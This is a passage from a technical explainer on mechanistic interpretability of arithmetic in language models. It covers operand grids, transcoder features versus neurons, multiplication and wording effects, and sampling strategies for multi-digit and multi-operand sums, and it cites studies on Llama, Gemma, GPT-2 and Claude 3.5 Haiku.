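Shabalin and Piotrowski measured the problem in open models, using transcoders that each cover a single layer. They compared the Jacobians of the MLP and the transcoder, which are tables of how the outputs respond to small changes in the input. In Gemma 3 4B, the similarity was about 0.3, where 1 is a perfect match. Nearly all of that similarity came from features that closely match individual neurons, and the other features alone reached about 0.05.

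A score of 0.3 may be less of a problem than it seems. Olah argues that a good transcoder shouldn't match the Jacobian perfectly, because neurons that represent several concepts at once add small effects that a clean description should leave out. The difference between the two groups of features is harder to dismiss. Features that matched neurons were also much more likely to reappear when Shabalin and Piotrowski retrained a transcoder from a different random start.

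Their results for addition divide in the same way. They looked for transcoder features matching the 28 addition neurons that Feucht and colleagues had found in Llama 3.1 8B. The matching features had grids similar to those of the neurons, and removing their contributions reduced addition accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%. Features that matched less closely wrote to the same part of the residual stream but had no strong effect on the answers, and Shabalin and Piotrowski regard them as artefacts of training.

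It is still uncertain whether this applies to Haiku's lookup-table features. In two open cross-layer transcoders, the features that write most heavily to later layers tend to match neurons least. Shabalin and Piotrowski take this as a preliminary sign that these connections to later layers don't reflect the model's own computation. They didn't test the connections by intervention, and both models are much smaller than frontier models. The most direct check on the _6 + _9 feature would be to look for Haiku neurons with the same grid and output weights, then switch off those neurons instead of the feature.

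## Do the patterns carry over to multiplication, other wordings and other models?

Nearly all the grids so far cover sums of two numbers below 100, in one fixed wording. A researcher can draw a grid for any prompt that contains two numbers, but some shapes mean something different for other operations, and a unit may behave differently when the wording changes.

### Multiplication

On a grid for "a×b=", rules about the operands look the same as before, and only rules about the answer change shape. The rule "a ends in 6" still gives ten stripes, and "a ends in 6 and b ends in 9" still gives a lattice.

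Pairs with the same product lie on a hyperbola, a curve that falls steeply at first and then flattens out. Most of the curve passes between whole numbers, so it colours very few cells. The sum 95 covers 96 cells, but the product 95 covers only four: "1×95", "5×19", "19×5" and "95×1". Even 720, which has many divisors, covers only 18. A feature that responds to only one exact product could easily look like noise, and a rule that drops features active on fewer than 10 prompts would often remove it.

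In multiplication, unlike in addition, operand pairs on the same diagonal can have different answers. Along the line a + b = 95, the product ranges from 0 to 2,256. A unit that is active along this line on a multiplication grid is responding to the sum of the operands, although the prompt asks for their product.

Rules about the last digit become lattices of unequal density:

| Last digit of the product | Pairs of last digits that give it | Cells |
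|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27 | 2,700 |
| 5 | 9 | 900 |
| 2, 4, 6 or 8 | 12 each | 1,200 each |
| 1, 3, 7 or 9 | 4 each | 400 each |

A product ends in 1 only if the operands end in 1 and 1, 3 and 7, 7 and 3, or 9 and 9. It ends in 5 if one operand ends in 5 and the other is odd, which gives dotted columns crossing dotted rows.

The rectangle test also works for multiplication, because its proof doesn't depend on the operation, but the results differ from those for addition. The rule "the product ends in 1" fails, because the cells (11, 11) and (13, 17) fit it while the other two corners have products that end in 7 and 3. The rule "the product ends in 5" passes. If each operand contributes 2 when it ends in 5, 1 when it ends in another odd digit and 0 when it is even, the total is at least 3 exactly when the product ends in 5. A unit can therefore implement this rule without a lookup-table step,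 which isn't possible for the rule "the sum ends in 5".

The unequal densities also change the scores. A unit that responds equally to all odd products is active on 2,500 cells. Its AUROC is 0.91 for "the product ends in 5" and 0.89 for "the product ends in 1", compared with 0.78 for sums. A cut-off of 0.9 therefore excludes such a unit on the addition grid but accepts it here for "the product ends in 5". Some divisibility rules also cover much more of the grid than they do for sums. The product is divisible by 3 on 56% of the grid, so a neuron unrelated to the rule would come close to the 0.6 that Nikankin and colleagues require for a label.

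Answer length is another problem. Llama 3 models write numbers up to 999 as one token, but only 3,390 of the 10,000 products are that small. On the other two thirds of the grid, the model has to produce only the beginning of the answer at the "=" token, so the plot would combine two different tasks.

Few product grids have been published. The main examples are in the appendix of Nikankin and colleagues' paper, where the operands go up to 300. Only about 6% of the cells in those grids have a product below 1,000, and they lie in a strip along the two axes. We can't infer anything about the neuron from an empty cell outside that strip.

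The appendix's subtraction and multiplication examples include neuron 1647 in layer 29, which is labeled "the result is divisible by 8". The ten numbers it promotes most, including 192, 384 and 576, are all divisible by 16. The list of candidate rules didn't include divisibility by 16, so the label may be broader than the neuron's real rule. No one seems to have published multiplication operand grids for transcoder features.

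### Other wordings

Naganna and colleagues tested whether models use the same neurons for arithmetic when the wording changes. They gave Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.2-1B the same problems as symbols, as Python code and as word problems. The wording greatly affected the models' accuracy. The table shows how many of the 2,520 multiplication problems with one-token answers each model got right.

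| Model | Symbols | Code | Word problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 75.4% | 96.9% | 65.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 65.0% | 90.3% | 49.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 21.0% | 73.3% | 48.2% |

For each wording, the researchers ranked neurons by their effect on the answer, then kept those that ranked highly in all three. The overlap was greatest when they considered the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer and shrank when they included weaker ones. This suggests that the wordings share a core set of neurons, while other neurons matter mainly in one wording.

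They also took problems that a model solved in one wording but failed in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. In Llama-3-8B, this repaired more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction, and 80–85% in multiplication. Copying activations from the same number of randomly chosen neurons repaired almost none.

The result shows that the later layers use these activations in much the same way in all three wordings. It is weaker evidence that the neurons follow the same rules, because the copied activations come from a run in which the model answered correctly. In the failed run, the same neurons had different activations on the same operands, so their grids for the two wordings must differ in at least those cells.

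The labels give more direct evidence about the rules. In Llama-3-8B, 53.9% of the shared addition neurons had the same types of label in all three wordings, compared with 5.2% when the researchers shuffled the labels. For multiplication, the figures were 20.1% and 2.4%. Agreement was far above chance for both operations, but the average over all four operations was 30.6%, so most neurons changed at least one type of label when the wording changed.

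Some types of label changed more than others. For addition, the number of labels for digit patterns in the result stayed nearly constant, at 808 for symbols, 800 for code and 758 for word problems. Labels for operand ranges fell from 167 for symbols to 96 for code. Different rules can have the same type of label, so a stricter test would be to draw each neuron's grid in all three wordings and correlate the grids cell by cell.

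The evidence for Claude 3.5 Haiku is a single example. Lindsey and colleagues asked the model "What is 36+59?" in a chat and found the same operand, lookup-table and sum features as in the shorter prompt. When they asked how it had got the answer, the reply was that it added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, which doesn't match the features.

### The same units in ordinary text

Haiku's _6 + _9 feature is active in many texts that contain no plus sign. One is a table of astronomical measurements in which an observation starts at minute 6. Earlier observations lasted 38 or 39 minutes, so the model predicts that this one ends at minute 45. In the journal citation described earlier, swapping the feature for _9 + _9 changed the predicted year from 1995 to 1998. The citation's graph contains five features recognisable from the plain sums, as well as features for journals founded around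 1960 or in years ending in 0.

Another example fits the label less well. Costs in a table rise by $8,970 a month, and the feature is active as the model goes from $26,880 to a figure that starts with 35. Neither 26,880 nor 8,970 ends in 6 or 9. The thousands go from 26 to 35, a step of 9, but only because 8,970 is close to 9,000 or because the hundreds carry over. The operand grid can't show what counts as an operand here, since its prompts always present two whole numbers.

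These examples still look like one general rule. Each requires an addition, and the swap in the citation changed the answer as the rule predicts. The same kind of feature can also supply an intermediate result. In "(4 + 5) * 3", for example, other features that respond to the type of expression help steer the model away from answering 9.

The Llama neurons that Arora and colleagues found are harder to classify. Their grids show digit rules, but their automatic descriptions concern other things:

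| Neuron | Property of the sum | AUROC | Description from ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|
| L24/N8034+ | tens digit is 6 | 0.882 | historical events, notably to do with Lyndon B. Johnson |
| L28/N3626− | ends in 3 | 0.952 | references to a date |
| L21/N10677− | ends in 1 | 0.999 | the word "and" before lists |

A language model wrote 20 candidate descriptions for each neuron, and the published description is the one that best helped a second model predict the neuron's activity. This selection favours descriptions of what is common in ordinary text, where sums are rare.

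Johnson was president from 1963 to 1969, so texts about him contain many years with a tens digit of 6. The neuron may respond when the next number is likely to have that digit, whether the number is a year or a sum. Arora and colleagues likewise read some of the descriptions as indirect hints at the digit rule. On the grid, "the sum has a tens digit of 6" and "the next number has a tens digit of 6" colour the same cells, as long as the model answers correctly. Ordinary text can distinguish the two rules, because if the broader one is right, the neuron should respond before "1964" in an article about football but not in a passage about Johnson that contains no numbers.

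The neuron with the cleanest digit rule responds to sums that end in 1, but its description mentions the word "and", which has no such connection with those sums. The neuron may respond to two unrelated things, or the description may be poor. It would help to check whether the lists in question tend to continue with a number ending in 1.

Units with several uses also occur in much smaller models. In *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained a small transformer to add, copied its weights into a larger one and trained that to subtract as well. In one such model, 42 of the 48 copied components were still used for addition and 40 were used for subtraction with a positive answer, so at least 34 were used for both. Each component is an attention head or a whole MLP layer at one token position, not a single neuron, but a grid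 of addition prompts would still miss its role in subtraction.

A clean grid therefore shows only that a feature follows one rule on 10,000 very similar prompts. On other prompts, the feature may follow a broader rule or do something unrelated.

### Open models

Outside Anthropic, researchers have reproduced the circuit-tracing method more often than the plots. A joint review by Lindsey and colleagues on the website Neuronpedia describes a free library that traces circuits in small open models such as Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. Users had made more than 7,000 graphs on the site by the time of the review. The replications listed in the review cover state capitals, antonyms, ambiguous sentences and spelling, but none includes operand grids.

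The closest example is Goodfire's study of how GPT-2 completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a number above 11. One feature is active only when the first year ends in a number close to 11, and it promotes larger numbers. Another promotes even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help with this task. The task has only one operand, so the plot would be a strip of cells instead of a grid, but the method would be the same.

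The review also notes that each graph explains a single prompt. A graph can show how a model computes 57 + 39, but not directly how the model adds in general. The authors suggest merging graphs from many prompts. An operand grid already combines results from many prompts for one unit at a time.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* includes operand grids for the open transcoder features that match Llama's addition neurons. Others could easily draw more, since the library's PyPI page, *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*, lists ready-made transcoders for Gemma-3 models with up to 27 billion parameters, Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion and GPT-OSS with 20 billion. So far, though, the lattice of a lookup-table feature is well documented only in Anthropic's models.

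### Longer numbers and more operands

If a model writes numbers one digit at a time, a grid at the "=" token can miss the units for the ones digit. To see them for "36+59=", a researcher has to add the 9 of the answer, 95, to the prompt and draw a second grid at that token. Answers of different lengths have to be handled separately because the position of the ones digit depends on the length.

Digits also make better axes for long numbers. Quirke and colleagues studied models that add numbers of five or more digits, with one token per digit. Their models sort each pair of digits by whether it carries (a total of 10 or more), might carry (exactly 9) or can't carry (8 or less). On a 10 × 10 grid of digit pairs, these cases would form two triangles of 45 cells each, separated by a diagonal of 10. The models then combine the cases from right to left, so that a pair that adds up to 9 carries only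 if the pair to its right does.

A random sample of prompts can miss rare cases such as 55555 + 44445, where a carry passes through every digit. There are ten billion pairs of five-digit numbers, too many to plot in full. If every digit is equally likely, about 0.0045% of pairs have a carry through all five positions, and Quirke and colleagues give a lower figure, 0.002%. A random sample of 10,000 prompts would probably contain none, so the researchers added rare cases to the training data and tested them separately. An earlier one-layer model was right about 99% of the time but failed on long carries, a fault that a random sample could easily have missed.

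Multiplying long numbers requires yet another set of axes. *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026) divides multiplication by a single digit into subtasks for each digit of the answer. In 347 × 6, the tens digit of the answer is 8, the sum of the last digit of 4 × 6 = 24 and the 4 carried from 7 × 6 = 42. A unit that handles this step depends on two neighbouring digits of the same operand, so those two digits should be the axes, with one grid for each multiplier.

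With three operands, the square becomes a cube. For numbers below 100 it has a million cells, and the natural way to view it is in slices with the third number, c, held fixed. Unlike a single grid, the slices can show whether a unit responds to a + b or to the whole total. The diagonals of a unit that responds when a + b ends in 5 stay in the same place in every slice, while those of a unit that responds when a + b + c ends in 5 move as c changes. At c = 3, for example, they lie where a + b ends in 2. Averaging over c would hide the second unit's pattern completely, because the unit would respond 10% of the time in every cell.

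With more operands, researchers can test only a sample of the possible prompts. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) trained transformers to add four numbers from 0 to 999, which allows a trillion prompts. The models learned the leading digits of the answer before the later ones, even when the researchers reversed the digits of each operand. Grids drawn early in training might therefore show bands for the answer's approximate size but no pattern in its ones digit.

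Which patterns remain visible depends on how the researcher samples the grid and averages the results. Suppose both operands run from 0 to 999 and the budget is 10,000 prompts, or 1% of the grid. Averaging the results in blocks of 10 × 10 cells preserves wide bands but erases any pattern based on the ones digits, because each block contains all the last digits equally often. Plotting the results by the last digits of a and b preserves the ones-digit patterns but erases the bands. A pattern tied to one exact sum may disappear from both plots, since the sum 95, for example, would appear about once in the sample.

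Random sampling also leaves too few complete rectangles for the rectangle test, since only about 2,500 would have all four corners in the sample. Running every combination of 100 values of a and 100 values of b takes the same number of prompts and completes all 24.5 million rectangles in the smaller grid. The chosen values should include some neighbours and some that share a last digit, or the narrow diagonals and the lattices will be hard to recognise.
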